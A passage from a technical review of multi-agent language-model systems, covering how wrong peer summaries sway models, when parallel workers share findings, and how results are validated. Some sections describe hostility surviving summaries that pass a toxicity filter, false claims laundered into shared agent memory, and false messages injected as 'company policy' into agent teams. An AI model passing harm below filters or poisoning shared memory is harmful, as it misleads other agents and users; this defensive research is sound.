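The number of peers that agree also matters. In the same medical tests, one peer with an arbitrary wrong answer convinced the reader in none of 20 cases, but two with the same wrong answer did so in 15 of 40. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) varied how many of seven peers agreed with the reader rather than giving a wrong answer. Models with up to 4 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer 27.8% of the time when no peers agreed with them, 25.2% when two did, and 3.5% when four did. Most of the drop came when the wrong answer no longer had a majority. Models with at least 27 billion parameters adopted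 it 7.1% of the time when no peers agreed with them, and less often with each additional peer that did. A routing rule that sends a small model four similar summaries could therefore do more harm than one that includes some disagreement.

Readers that are already wrong can also switch to a different wrong answer. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), 56.8% of initially wrong answers changed to the peers' answer when all the peers agreed on the same wrong one. Such a switch doesn't change Pass@1, but it can make the result of the vote wrong.

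Reasoning before answering helps somewhat. In the study of resistance and receptivity, it was the only measure that raised both, in the tested subjects where the models could reliably work out the answers. But *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* describes cases where a model reasons its way to a wrong answer and keeps it even though all its peers are right.

### Newer models, and small ones

Newer models don't necessarily handle other workers' reasoning better. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) interrupted 15 open models partway through math problems that all of them could solve, and inserted part of the model's own reasoning about a different problem. On average, the models returned to the original problem and solved it 74.9% of the time. The small Qwen3-1.7B did so 98.4% of the time, but Qwen3-32B did so only 71.8% of the time, and AM-Thinking-32B, which had the best benchmark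 scores, only 33.4%.

Reasoning about a different problem should be easier to dismiss than a plausible but wrong summary. But that reasoning wasn't marked as coming from someone else, whereas LeaP labels its summaries as messages from peers. The result mainly shows that a system's builders can't infer from a model's benchmark scores how well it will dismiss such text.

Li and Goyal also gave ten of the models correct but unfinished reasoning from stronger models, on mathematics problems that the ten could almost never solve alone. On the problems that were hard for all ten, no model solved more than 9.2%. In some cases the inserted text already contained the answer, but the model still followed a different line of reasoning. LeaP's paths received conclusions, which may be easier to use than just the beginning of another argument.

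In 2026, *Share More, Search Less* compared LeaP with its own method, which gives all workers the same short findings, on two newer Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters. Its method was more accurate in the same wall-clock time. The comparison tests each method as a whole, including when workers share, so it doesn't isolate the effect of routing or show how the newer models handled wrong summaries.

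Small models often fail to write a usable summary. In one of LeaP's examples, R1-7B used up its 256 tokens on intermediate equations and its summary ended just before the result, so its peers received the steps without the conclusion. In another example, the larger QwQ-32B read the summaries but wrote that it was alone and continued without using them.

Training reduced the problem. The researchers used a 32-billion-parameter model with LeaP to write solutions to about 1,000 older AIME problems, then trained the small models on the solutions that had a correct answer and summaries below the length limit. Compared with LeaP without training, Pass@1 on the three mathematics sets rose from 25.7% to 28.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 48.0% to 49.9% for R1-7B. R1-14B hardly changed. Training on solutions without exchanges didn't help, so the gains apparently came from learning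 to write and use summaries.

Majority voting benefited most from training. For the smallest model, untrained LeaP had lowered average majority-vote accuracy from 36.7% to 35.6%, and training raised it to 45.6%. Each of the three sets has at most thirty problems, so this gain amounts to only about seven problems.

### Harm that survives a clean summary

A summary can also remove the signs that a filter detects while keeping the harmful content. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this with hostility instead of factual errors in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*. They simulated chains of replies to political posts from Reddit. Each pair of runs used the same random seed and differed only in whether the first agent to reply was told to be hostile or constructive. The later agents had neutral instructions and read the previous message and a running summary of under 80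 words, which GPT-4o-mini updated after every message. A classifier scored each text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold.

In 200 pairs of runs, every summary scored below the threshold and would have passed a filter. The average score was 0.085 after a hostile start and 0.0007 after a constructive one. Later replies still averaged 0.141 after a hostile start, compared with 0.001 after a constructive one. Wang and colleagues call this difference of 0.140 the *sub-threshold propagation gap*, which counts only replies written after a summary that would have passed the filter. In their examples, the summary left out the insults but still described two hostile camps.

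Part of this gap came from the previous message, which the agents could read directly. When they saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097, but a second measure, the average shift in later replies, was just 0.012. Every summary in this setting passed the filter, so the two measures should have been about equal. Some hostility seems to survive summarizing, but it isn't clear how much.

Wang and colleagues then compared several controls:

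| Control | Average shift in later replies | Sub-threshold gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.168 | 0.140 |
| Rewrite summaries above the threshold | 0.024 | 0.086 |
| Keep toxic messages out of the summary | 0.041 | 0.103 |
| Replace toxic messages with a placeholder before storing them | 0.003 | 0.0004 |
| Rewrite toxic messages before storing them | 0.007 | 0.0006 |

They conclude that a system should clean messages before summarizing them, because a finished summary may contain nothing for a filter to catch. The table only partly supports this. One control that acts before summarizing, keeping toxic messages out of the summary, left most of the gap. The two controls that nearly closed the gap also stopped the next agent from reading the original message. The effect of rewriting summaries is puzzling, because the rule applies only above the threshold and no summary reached it in the run without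 controls.

A test with Llama-3.1-8B was inconclusive because the gap without any control was only 0.015, with a standard error of 0.008, which left little to reduce. Replacing toxic messages with a placeholder left the gap at 0.014, and rewriting both the messages and the summaries reduced it to 0.001. The safest approach is to clean every copy that a later agent can read, including the original message.

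The summary about nine countries could pass a filter in the same way, because it leaves out the column heading that would have revealed the mistake.

### What a shared entry should carry

These failures suggest that an entry should include its claim, source, status and conditions. None of these experiments tested all four together, but each item addresses a specific problem.

The claim should come first, so that it isn't lost if the entry gets cut off, as R1-7B's summary was. It should also be narrow, because "This country had savings of 33% in 2001" is easier to check than "nine countries meet the condition".

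The source should be something the reader can open, such as a file and a column, not an argument for the claim. Arguments make wrong claims more convincing. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 64.4% of the time when it saw only the answer and 87.0% of the time when it also saw wrong reasoning about the question. Both rates are high because the sample consisted of questions on which GPT-4o was easy to sway, but the difference shows the effect of the reasoning. A file and column would have let a reader catch the misread savings figure.

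The status should record how the worker got the result, what it checked, and whether it relied on another worker's entry. Otherwise, two copies of one reading look like independent agreement, which makes readers more likely to accept the result. Wording also affects what readers accept. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues found that readers adopted a wrong answer in 42% of cases when a peer stated it confidently and in 14% when the peer hedged. Hedging could also make readers ignore right answers, so the entry should hedge only where there is real doubt.

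The summary should also say specifically what is in doubt. In Gong and colleagues' tests, an "unverified" label didn't help. Telling the reader exactly where the message was wrong improved accuracy more than a general warning did, but pointing to the wrong place didn't help. A worker can rarely locate its own mistakes, but it can list the parts it hasn't checked.

The conditions should include the assumptions behind the result and the version of the data or file. Otherwise a team that treats missing years differently may reuse the list of nine countries unchanged, and workers may still rely on a note about a bug on line 40 after the file has been edited.

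For the misread figure, the whole entry might be: "Country X had savings of 33% of GDP in 2001, so it fails. Read by program from column 45 of the World Bank file; heading not checked. Missing years count as failures." This is about twice as long as a headline in Learning to Share and much shorter than a full LeaP summary. A reader can catch the mistake in one step by opening column 45 and seeing that its heading is "2000".

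## When and how often to share

Even a correct, clear and properly sourced entry can come too late to keep other workers from duplicating the work. Sharing it early can also do harm, because those workers may drop approaches that would have turned out better.

Some systems let every worker read the others' text token by token. Collaborative Parallel Thinking (CPT), the method in *Share More, Search Less*, exchanges findings every 2,048 tokens, and LeaP exchanges summaries about every 4,000. In Learning to Share, a new entry can appear after any step, and teams read it on demand. M1-Parallel combines results only at the end.

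If workers exchange results every T tokens, a new result reaches the other workers after an average delay of T/2 tokens. At 20 tokens per second, that is about 50 seconds when T is 2,048 and 100 seconds when T is 4,000. Shorter intervals reduce this delay, but they leave less time to select what to share and less time for workers to find anything on their own.

### Reading unfinished text

*Hogwild! Inference* (Rodionov, Garipov et al., 2025) ran several copies of one model ("workers") on the same problem and let each read the others' text as it appeared. A prompt told the workers to cooperate and avoid repeating each other's work, but they had to agree on how to divide it themselves, without assigned roles or subtasks. About every 1,000 tokens, the system also asked one of them whether it was doing redundant work. Without this question, workers often focused so much on their own text that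 they missed that another worker had already found a mistake or solved the problem.

Each worker sees the task first, then all finished paragraphs in the order they were completed, then the other workers' unfinished paragraphs, and finally its own. The same paragraph therefore sits at a different position for each worker. A model caches its intermediate results for every token it has read, and these depend on the token's position, so each worker would normally need its own copy of the cache. In most current models, however, the link between two tokens depends only on the distance between them. If a new token is at position i and a stored paragraph should start at position k, the system can leave the paragraph at position 0 and treat the new token as if it were at i − k, which lets all workers use the same stored copy.

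On one GPU, a single worker running a compressed version of QwQ-32B took 417 seconds to write 8,192 tokens. Two workers wrote the same total in 228 seconds, and four in 121. Extra workers save time only if their tokens are useful. The table shows the share of olympiad problems the full model solved at each limit on tokens per worker.

| Tokens per worker | Mathematics, one worker | Mathematics, two workers | Physics, one worker | Physics, two workers |
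|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 40.9% | 52.0% | 22.9% | 27.1% |
| 4,096 | 57.0% | 60.9% | 26.0% | 33.2% |
| 8,192 | 65.3% | 66.5% | 31.4% | 38.1% |
| 16,384 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 36.1% | 39.0% |

In each row, two workers take only about 10% longer than one, so adding the second worker clearly helps when time is short. On mathematics, this gain almost disappears as the time limit grows.

Splitting the same total number of tokens between two workers that share their results saved time, but it lowered accuracy on mathematics, though not on physics. Two workers with 2,048 tokens each write as much as one worker with 4,096, in a little over half the time. On mathematics, the pair solved 52.0% of the problems, compared with 57.0% for the single worker. With 16,384 tokens in total, the pair was more than eight points behind (66.5% against 74.8%). On physics, the pair was one to two points ahead of a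 single worker that wrote the same total.

*Group Think* (Hsu, Buffelli and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on tasks that are easier to divide. When the workers had to list 100 male names, they split up the names by cultural origin, although the prompt told them only to avoid duplicates. At first, N workers filled the list almost N times as fast as one. Four workers took about half as long as one to find the shortest routes between all pairs of five points.

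The same study also compared these workers with workers that couldn't see each other. With few tokens, both did about equally well, because coordination takes tokens. With more tokens or more workers, the separate workers increasingly repeated each other's work and fell behind. On short programming tasks, a single worker levelled off far from a complete program, while groups of four or more often came close to one.

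These results measure coverage, not accuracy. For the lists, Hsu and colleagues divided the number of distinct items by the number required and capped the result at 1, so a wrong name counts as much as a right one. They measured time in tokens per worker, assuming that seconds would be roughly proportional.

### No point at which to filter

When workers share every token as they generate it, no rule can screen results before the others see them. In Hogwild! Inference, other workers can use a new token even before it has passed through all the layers of the model. If a worker writes that a country had savings of 33% in 2001, the figure enters the other workers' context before the sentence is finished, and it stays there even if a correction appears further down. Rodionov and colleagues mention deleting past steps only as an idea for future work.

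The amount of text is also a problem. Every worker reads everything the others write, so six workers that have written 8,192 tokens each share a context of about 49,000 tokens. With QwQ-32B, three and four workers did better than two. Six did better still on small budgets but levelled off at a somewhat lower accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues suspect that the combined text exceeded the length the model had been trained for. Even with two workers, small models strayed from the task, Qwen3-1.7B more than the 4-billion-parameter version.

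In one variant of the system, workers see only each other's finished paragraphs, so a filter could check each paragraph once it is complete. This variant was clearly less accurate than token-level sharing when given little time, but it caught up when given more. GPT-4o also rated the variant's workers as less cooperative, which fits the idea that they take longer to notice duplicate work. Immediate sharing is therefore most valuable in short runs. In longer runs, the delay needed for a filter might reduce accuracy only slightly, though Rodionov and colleagues didn't test one.

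### How CPT decides when to share

CPT exchanges findings less often, during a chosen period. It runs up to 128 workers on one problem. They all pause every 2,048 tokens, and the model extracts findings such as intermediate conclusions, counterexamples and useful checks from each worker's new text. Findings that pass a duplicate check go into a common pool.

At first, the workers only write to the pool and don't see it. The system counts the new findings added at each pause and averages the counts over windows of three pauses. If gⱼ is the average for window j, the gain ratio is

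rⱼ = gⱼ / (g₁ + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The ratio compares the current rate of discovery with the rate at the start of the same problem. Once it falls below the start threshold of 0.4, the system begins to show the pool to all workers, or a random 512 entries if the pool is larger. Once the ratio falls below the stop threshold of 0.1, the exchange ends, and every worker finishes alone.

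Suppose the workers add an average of 200 new findings per pause in the first window, then 120, 70, 30 and 15 in the next four. As fractions of the first window's average, these are 0.60, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.075. Sharing begins after the third window, when each worker has written 18,432 tokens, and ends after the fifth, at 30,720.

The gain ratio measures how fast new findings appear, not whether they are right. It also falls when all the workers settle on the same mistake, and when some of them finish and stop contributing. CPT does not check whether a finding is correct before broadcasting it. The rule against duplicates could even keep an error from being corrected. If "the remainder is 12" enters the pool first, a later "the remainder is 14" may well be similar enough for the system to drop it.

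The researchers ran 64 separate workers on HMMT contest problems and sorted the findings at each step into new ones and duplicates. As the search went on, the workers produced fewer new findings and more duplicates, which is the reason for waiting to share. With CPT, they produced fewer duplicates per step and about as many new findings, so they had not simply become less productive.

In the earlier test, attempts that started with a ready-made pool of findings used far fewer tokens and were more accurate, so sharing at the beginning is not harmful in itself. But that pool held findings from every stage of previous attempts. When workers share at the start of a live search, they have only preliminary findings to contribute.

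### What the thresholds change

The researchers varied both thresholds with 64 workers running a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The accuracy figures are Pass@1. With the stop threshold fixed at 0.1, the start threshold had these effects:

| Start threshold | HMMT24 | HMMT25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (share at once) | 53.05%, 449 s | 63.37%, 393 s |
| 0.60 | 56.74%, 447 s | 66.22%, 395 s |
| 0.50 | 58.78%, 453 s | 65.28%, 400 s |
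| 0.40 | 58.35%, 457 s | 66.79%, 403 s |
| 0.30 | 53.94%, 436 s | 59.67%, 380 s |

On HMMT24, waiting until the ratio fell below 0.40 raised accuracy by 5.3 points compared with sharing immediately and took only 8 seconds longer. Early sharing saved about 9% of tokens on HMMT24 and 12% on HMMT25, but this barely shortened the runs, perhaps partly because a run lasts until its slowest worker finishes.

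Waiting until 0.30 lost nearly all of this gain on HMMT24, and on HMMT25 it did worse than sharing at once. A likely reason is that sharing then started too late to help many workers. The system can start sharing only at the end of each 6,144-token window, and the average worker writes about 24,000 tokens, so a delay of one or two windows leaves little time to use the pool.

It isn't clear when workers began sharing under the "share at once" setting. The printed algorithm calculates its first ratio after the second window, so even a threshold of 1.00 would delay sharing until each worker had written 12,288 tokens. The researchers describe this setting as immediate, so their program may treat it as a special case. If it doesn't, the experiment compares sharing halfway through with sharing somewhat later.

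The stop threshold involves a real trade-off between speed and accuracy. With the start threshold fixed at 0.4, the results were:

| Stop threshold | HMMT24 | HMMT25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never stop) | 57.86%, 482 s | 66.94%, 410 s |
| 0.10 | 58.35%, 457 s | 66.79%, 403 s |
| 0.20 | 56.60%, 413 s | 65.33%, 380 s |
| 0.30 | 56.75%, 395 s | 64.58%, 354 s |

Stopping at a threshold of 0.10 instead of never stopping saved 25 seconds on HMMT24 and 7 on HMMT25, with no clear loss of accuracy. Raising the threshold to 0.30 saved another 62 seconds on HMMT24 and 49 on HMMT25, but lowered accuracy by 1.6 and 2.2 points, respectively.

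Each contest has only about thirty problems, so one problem is worth more than three points. Each setting's result is an average over eight runs of 64 workers, which removes much of the luck in individual attempts but not the luck in which problems the contest included. The best start threshold differs between the two contests, and the order of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 probably means little. But on both contests, all three beat both sharing immediately and waiting until 0.30. The default settings also did best or nearly best on these same problems, so CPT's main results on HMMT may be slightly inflated.

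### What the exchange costs

With 64 workers, extracting findings and removing duplicates took 15% to 19% of the running time across four contests and two models, or 54 to 118 seconds per problem. Extraction alone took 10% to 13% of the time but, by the researchers' estimate, only 1% to 2% of the computation. It mainly adds delay because the model writes the findings one token at a time while all the workers wait.

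Reprocessing old text adds the larger share of computation. CPT puts the pool in the prompt before each worker's own reasoning, so a change to the pool invalidates the stored results for everything after it, and the model may have to process the worker's whole text again. If sharing begins at 12,288 tokens and the pool changes at that point and at each of the next four pauses, each worker reprocesses 12,288 + 14,336 + 16,384 + 18,432 + 20,480 = 81,920 tokens of its own reasoning to write 10,240 new ones.

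Models read much faster than they write, so reading shared results adds less to the running time than one would expect from the numbers, but it does add computation. CPT compared well with the other methods on accuracy for a given time or number of generated tokens, but less well for a given amount of computation. A user with idle hardware may not mind the extra computation, but a provider that serves many users at once probably would.

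LeaP avoids most of this by inserting summaries at the point each worker has reached, so the earlier text stays valid. Hogwild! Inference avoids it by adjusting positions. CPT builds a new prompt each time, so it can replace outdated findings more easily than either.

### Sharing only at the end

Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, trained small models to keep parallel lines of reasoning separate until a final stage. Each line starts with a different trained marker, which encourages the lines to differ. The same model then writes one answer from all the lines, reusing stored results from the first stage so that it doesn't have to process the text again. With eight lines, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored an average of 63.2% on four mathematics sets, compared with 60.4% for a majority vote over eight attempts by the original model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores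 were 77.0% and 76.4%.

All the lines stop as soon as one of them finishes. On the 2024 AIME, the smaller model with eight lines scored 48.1% under this rule and 42.5% when it waited for half or all of the lines to finish. Stopping early was also faster. Wen and colleagues think that lines of equal length contribute more evenly to the final answer, while a very long one can dominate it.

In M1-Parallel, by contrast, waiting for all the teams raised accuracy. The two results are compatible because M1-Parallel discards unfinished teams' work when it takes the first answer, while ParaThinker still uses the unfinished lines of reasoning.

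Wen and colleagues kept the lines of reasoning separate because, as in the LeaP tests, their model rarely recovered from a bad opening. They call this tunnel vision, and it got worse as the opening got longer. If all workers read the same finding early, it could have a similar effect on all of them at once.

### Why true results can hurt if they come early

Suppose three workers can choose between two ways of solving a task. The familiar method works half the time. The new one works 60% of the time, but nobody knows this. Each worker tries the new method five times and drops it if it works fewer than three times. Each worker therefore has a 31.7% chance of dropping the better method. If the workers decide separately, all three drop it only 3.2% of the time (0.317³).

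Now suppose they share their results, all of them true, and drop the method if it worked fewer than eight times out of fifteen. This happens 21.3% of the time, and then nobody is left to discover the mistake. Pooling the evidence makes each worker less likely to be wrong (21.3% instead of 31.7%), but it makes the group almost seven times as likely to lose the better method.

In 2007, the philosopher of science Kevin Zollman simulated communities of scientists facing a similar choice. Scientists who saw only a few colleagues' results took longer to agree, but they more often agreed on the better method. This effect depends on the evidence being weak. If each of the three workers tries the new method 50 times before sharing, the pooled results mislead them only about 0.5% of the time, so there is little reason to limit sharing.

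The appendix to *Share More, Search Less* expresses the trade-off as an equation. Let L be the sum of what the workers learn about the answer, counted separately for each worker, and let R be the part that is counted more than once. The group's knowledge is then L − R, and

gain from sharing = (L with sharing − L without) + (R without sharing − R with)

If four workers learn two units each without sharing, and three of the eight units are repetitions, the group knows five units. Suppose sharing cuts the repetitions to one but also makes the workers explore less, and they learn only five units in total, counting the repetition. The group then knows four units, one fewer than before, even though sharing removed most of the duplicate work. The equation follows from the definitions, so it can't show which effect is larger in practice.

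### Networks and breaks

Organization researchers have studied the same problem with rugged landscapes, which have many peaks (solutions better than all similar ones) but only one best solution. In a common version, the *NK landscape*, each solution is a string of N zeros and ones, and a number K controls the ruggedness, as *Impact of centrality on cooperative processes* (2016) explains. There is one peak when K = 0 and an average of 2^N/(N + 1) peaks when K = N − 1, or about 93 peaks among 1,024 solutions for N = 10. A searcher who improves a solution one digit at a time usually gets stuck on one of the lower peaks.

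In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups of searchers on moderately rugged landscapes of this kind. According to *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014), they found that networks in which information travelled quickly lowered average scores by reducing the variety of solutions in the group. Losing variety wouldn't matter on a landscape with a single peak, since every improvement leads toward that peak.

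Experiments with people show some benefit from keeping them apart part of the time. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) had groups of three look for the shortest route through a set of cities. Members saw each other's solutions all the time in some groups, never in others, and only in certain rounds in the rest. Groups in constant contact had good solutions on average but found the best route less often. Groups with intermittent contact found it about as often as groups with none, and their average solution was about as good as with constant contact. Their solutions improved most when they made contact after a period apart.

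People in that experiment also explored less when they could save and reload their own best solutions, much like people in constant contact. A shared memory that is always open might have the same effect on agents, even if they mostly reread their own entries.

*Collective minds*, a review, describes another experiment, in which Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd had groups of six people invent chemical compounds that built on earlier ones. Some groups worked together throughout, while others split into three pairs that exchanged members twice. The split groups got further. Two lines of work can only be combined into a new invention if both survive long enough for someone to combine them.

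Not all experiments agree. In 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 people search a hidden map for the point with the highest payoff. Each person saw the choices and payoffs of three others. Groups did better in networks where information had fewer steps to travel, even on complex maps, contrary to Lazer and Friedman's simulation. Mason and Watts suggested that people copied each other only partly and inaccurately, which preserved some variety. The evidence for the advantage isn't strong, because there were only eight networks. The advantage is statistically significant if each of the 232 games counts as a separate observation (p = 0.010), but not if each network does (p = 0.082).

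### Tests with language models

In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) repeated this experiment with 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b on the same eight networks. The agents had 15 rounds to search a 101-by-101 grid, on new maps with payoffs up to 100. Every shared payoff was correct, so any harm from sharing had to come from a loss of variety.

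The agents started with hardly any variety. In 7,677 of 7,680 cases, an agent first chose the exact centre of the grid, so all 16 agents learned the same thing in the first round. Adding a one-sentence instruction to choose the first point at random raised their average payoff over the whole game by 9.4 points. With the instruction, they came within one point of the maximum in 62% to 76% of games, depending on the complexity of the map, compared with 25% to 54% without it.

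The choice of network mattered much less. With random starts, agents earned about 1.4 points more for each one-step drop in the average distance between agents, or a little over two points across the whole range of networks. With the default start, there was no clear difference. Even on the most complex maps, fast networks didn't cause the harm that Lazer and Friedman had predicted.

The agents copied more than people did. With random starts, they chose a point close to a neighbour's previous choice 86% of the time, compared with 54% for people. By the last round, two agents were on average two or three grid points apart, while two people were about ten apart. Copying was also less strongly correlated with earnings among agents (0.42 with random starts and 0.25 with the default start) than among people (0.69).

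Two features of the test may explain why fast networks did no harm. First, the score added up the payoffs from every round, which rewards a group for agreeing quickly on a good point even if a better one exists. In the last round alone, the network made no measurable difference. Second, every agent read three neighbours in every round, so even the slowest network spread results quickly. No group worked alone for several rounds before sharing, unlike in CPT or the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues. The test is weak evidence against waiting, but it shows that identical agents may need help to start in different places.

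Reasoning tasks have no direct equivalent of a random starting point, but Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried something close in *OPE*. They first sampled 256 separate solutions to each HMMT problem from a 7-billion-parameter model. The share of problems with at least one correct solution kept rising with more samples, but majority-vote accuracy stopped improving after about 20 samples because most samples repeated the same wrong answers.

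Guo and colleagues then trained a model to write four short outlines of different approaches before any worker starts. Each worker follows one outline, so the workers start with different approaches without exchanging anything. They report that this improved accuracy, most of all on the hardest problems. However, the model writes all four outlines in a single piece of text, so if it misreads the question while writing them, all four workers start with the same mistake.

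## Checking results before others rely on them

The misread savings figure could get past most of the controls described so far because it looks useful, fits into a short entry, and may arrive just when other teams need it. Keeping it out requires validation, which checks whether the result is correct.

### What each check can catch

| Check | Cost | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a test | Usually seconds, once someone has written the test | Crashes, wrong formats, broken conditions | Anything the test doesn't cover |
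| Deriving the result again | About as much as the original work | Random slips | Mistakes that the second worker repeats |
| Consulting the source | One lookup, if the entry names the place | Misquoted and outdated values | Errors in the source itself |
| Asking another model | One or more model calls | Contradictions and implausible claims | Plausible errors |
| Counting agreement | Almost nothing | Mistakes that only one worker makes | Shared mistakes and copies |

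In the savings example, the faulty program reads the columns for 2000 to 2009 instead of 2001 to 2010. Checking that every country has ten values would miss the error, but checking that the first heading is "2001" would catch it. A second team that reruns the program would get the same wrong figure. Asking a model that is given only the entry wouldn't help either, so someone has to open the file.

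Asking models to check results can be very expensive. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared five such checks in *Sherlock*, a system from Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin. The model criticised its own answer, a larger model criticised it, the system took the majority of several answers, a judge model chose between independent answers, or models debated before a judge decided. A single check made a step take up to 28.9 times as long and cost up to 53.2 times as much. More expensive checks weren't always better, and some lowered accuracy.

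A check can damage a correct result. In one test, a judge model looked at several answers and either picked one or wrote a new one. On a set of programming problems, accuracy was 60.8% without a check, 76.2% when the judge picked an answer and 65.2% when it wrote a new one. On tasks that involved calling tools, accuracy was 65.8% without a check, 71.4% when the judge picked and 39.7% when it wrote. Ro and colleagues explain that the judge's special training had made it worse at following format instructions. It seems safer to let such a model accept or reject a shared result than to let it rewrite one.

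### Agreement between workers that read the same entries

When one team repeats another's entry, as Team 2 did earlier, its agreement adds no evidence. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, measured how much of this happens. Six agents worked through invented scenarios for six rounds with a shared memory that accepted every claim. Agents running Claude Opus 5 proposed 8.3 claims per scenario when they could read the memory and 2.2 when they couldn't. Over 60 scenarios, there were 28 false entries when they could read it and 27 when they couldn't. Reading the memory created a lot of apparent support but hardly any new errors.

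In another test, one agent received a false statement from two sources, the second of which had copied the first. The test compared different rules for whether the claim could enter the memory. A separate agent then answered a question using only the memory. The table shows how often it gave the false answer.

| Admission rule | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled as an official register |
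|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Vote over the cited sources | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| Judge model | 63% | 67% | 73% |
| Two sources, near-duplicates count once | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Official source required | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Perfect knowledge of who copied whom | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure is based on about 40 cases, or 20 in the last row. No real system has the information that the last rule uses. Even this rule let a false claim through in 95% of cases where a second source stated it independently, so knowing that two sources are independent doesn't show that they are right.

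The rule that counts near-duplicates only once also keeps out most true claims. Across all the scenarios, it admitted only 5% to 13% of them, depending on the model, compared with 12% to 31% of the false claims.

A false entry that nothing in the memory contradicted became the answer 97% to 99% of the time. When the memory also held a true entry, the agent gave only the false value in 15% of 160 cases and named both values in another 29%. This is a reason to keep a second, conflicting entry instead of merging it into the first. The true entry gave less protection when there were three or more false ones.

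Agents can mislead a vote without copying each other. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, a 2026 study of rumours, agents that read the same feed accepted false rumours more than half the time, both under a majority vote and with a judge that could see the original material.

As in Kohli's panel, judge models make similar mistakes even without shared state. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten small judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Three stronger judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right about 92% of the time on one test set. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, but it would have been right 98% of the time if their errors had been independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes the three judges equivalent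 to 1.4 independent ones.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes an alternative to counting votes, which merges repeated arguments and then examines the points where the workers' reasoning differs. This method can pick the correct answer even when only a minority of workers reached it, but if all the workers have copied the same misread figure, there is no disagreement to examine. A system could get real confirmation by having one worker derive the result again without access to the entry, though this repeats the work.

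### Checks by a central coordinator

A coordinator that sees every agent's results is well placed to notice contradictions. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, in 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. It reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, while a central coordinator limits the amplification to a factor of 4.4.

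| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Reported error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator and direct exchange | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The amplification figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the run logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often. The differences in the share of tasks left unsolved are small. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and the single agent on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. For the team with a coordinator, the ratio to the single agent is 1.01. Kim and colleagues put the task-level ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3.

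A simple model shows why 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers n agents with separate subtasks, where any uncaught error spoils the whole result. If each agent errs with probability p, the team fails with probability at most n × p, so the amplification can't exceed n. Kim and colleagues' main comparison used at most four agents, which would limit the amplification to four. In this model, a coordinator that catches a share d of the errors lowers the limit to n × (1 − d). Catching three quarters of them would cut the limit to a quarter, which is roughly the ratio of the reported 4.4 to 17.2.

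The independent agents' final step was also unusually weak. Unlike M1-Parallel, the system joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The team with a coordinator solved 9.3 percentage points more of the tasks but took 2.4 times as many turns. On average it did no better than a single agent, but the effect varied widely by task. The coordinator raised the share of solved tasks from 34.9% to 63.1% in financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, and lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2% in a planning game where each step depends on the last.

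Factual errors are a more direct measure of checking's effect. They fell by 22.7% on average in teams with a coordinator or a debate, and rose by 4.6% among independent agents. But a coordinator also divides up the work, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of its checks. Error amplification didn't predict success once other coordination measures were included (p = 0.66). Each arrangement had one amplification value for all benchmarks, so the effect of amplification is hard to separate from other differences between the arrangements.

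*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) questions whether teams need a coordinator to grow. Its agents publish messages to a common store and build on what they find there. Performance kept improving up to 128 agents, and the paper attributes earlier teams' weaker results to agents reading an unlimited number of messages. Seven working agents scored 19.4% with or without an eighth that failed at every step. But the failing agent published nothing, so this result doesn't apply to an agent that publishes mistakes.

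### A layer that checks single claims

Xie and colleagues, whose model of spreading errors appeared earlier, also built a layer that checks messages on their way between agents. It leaves the team's structure unchanged. A language model first splits each message into single claims, because one message can contain both true and false statements. A small model then compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims and gives it one of three marks:

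- Green means that the record supports the claim. It goes through.
- Red means that the record contradicts it. The layer stops the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it.
- Yellow means that the record neither supports nor contradicts it.

Under the low-intervention policy, yellow claims go through with a tag marking them as uncertain and stay out of the confirmed record. The balanced policy checks those from influential agents, such as coordinators and summarizers, and tags the rest. The strict policy checks them all. A check combines a search for outside evidence with a model's judgement, and a claim that remains unresolved keeps its tag. After a fixed number of failed rewrites, the layer removes the red claims and sends the rest, so the team doesn't get stuck.

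In each test run, the researchers inserted one false message into a team built with MetaGPT, AutoGen or LangGraph. They either stated the false claim plainly or presented it as company policy or an urgent security fix. The next table gives averages over all these settings. A run counts as protected if the false claim is absent from the final product, and as usable if the product is also complete enough to use.

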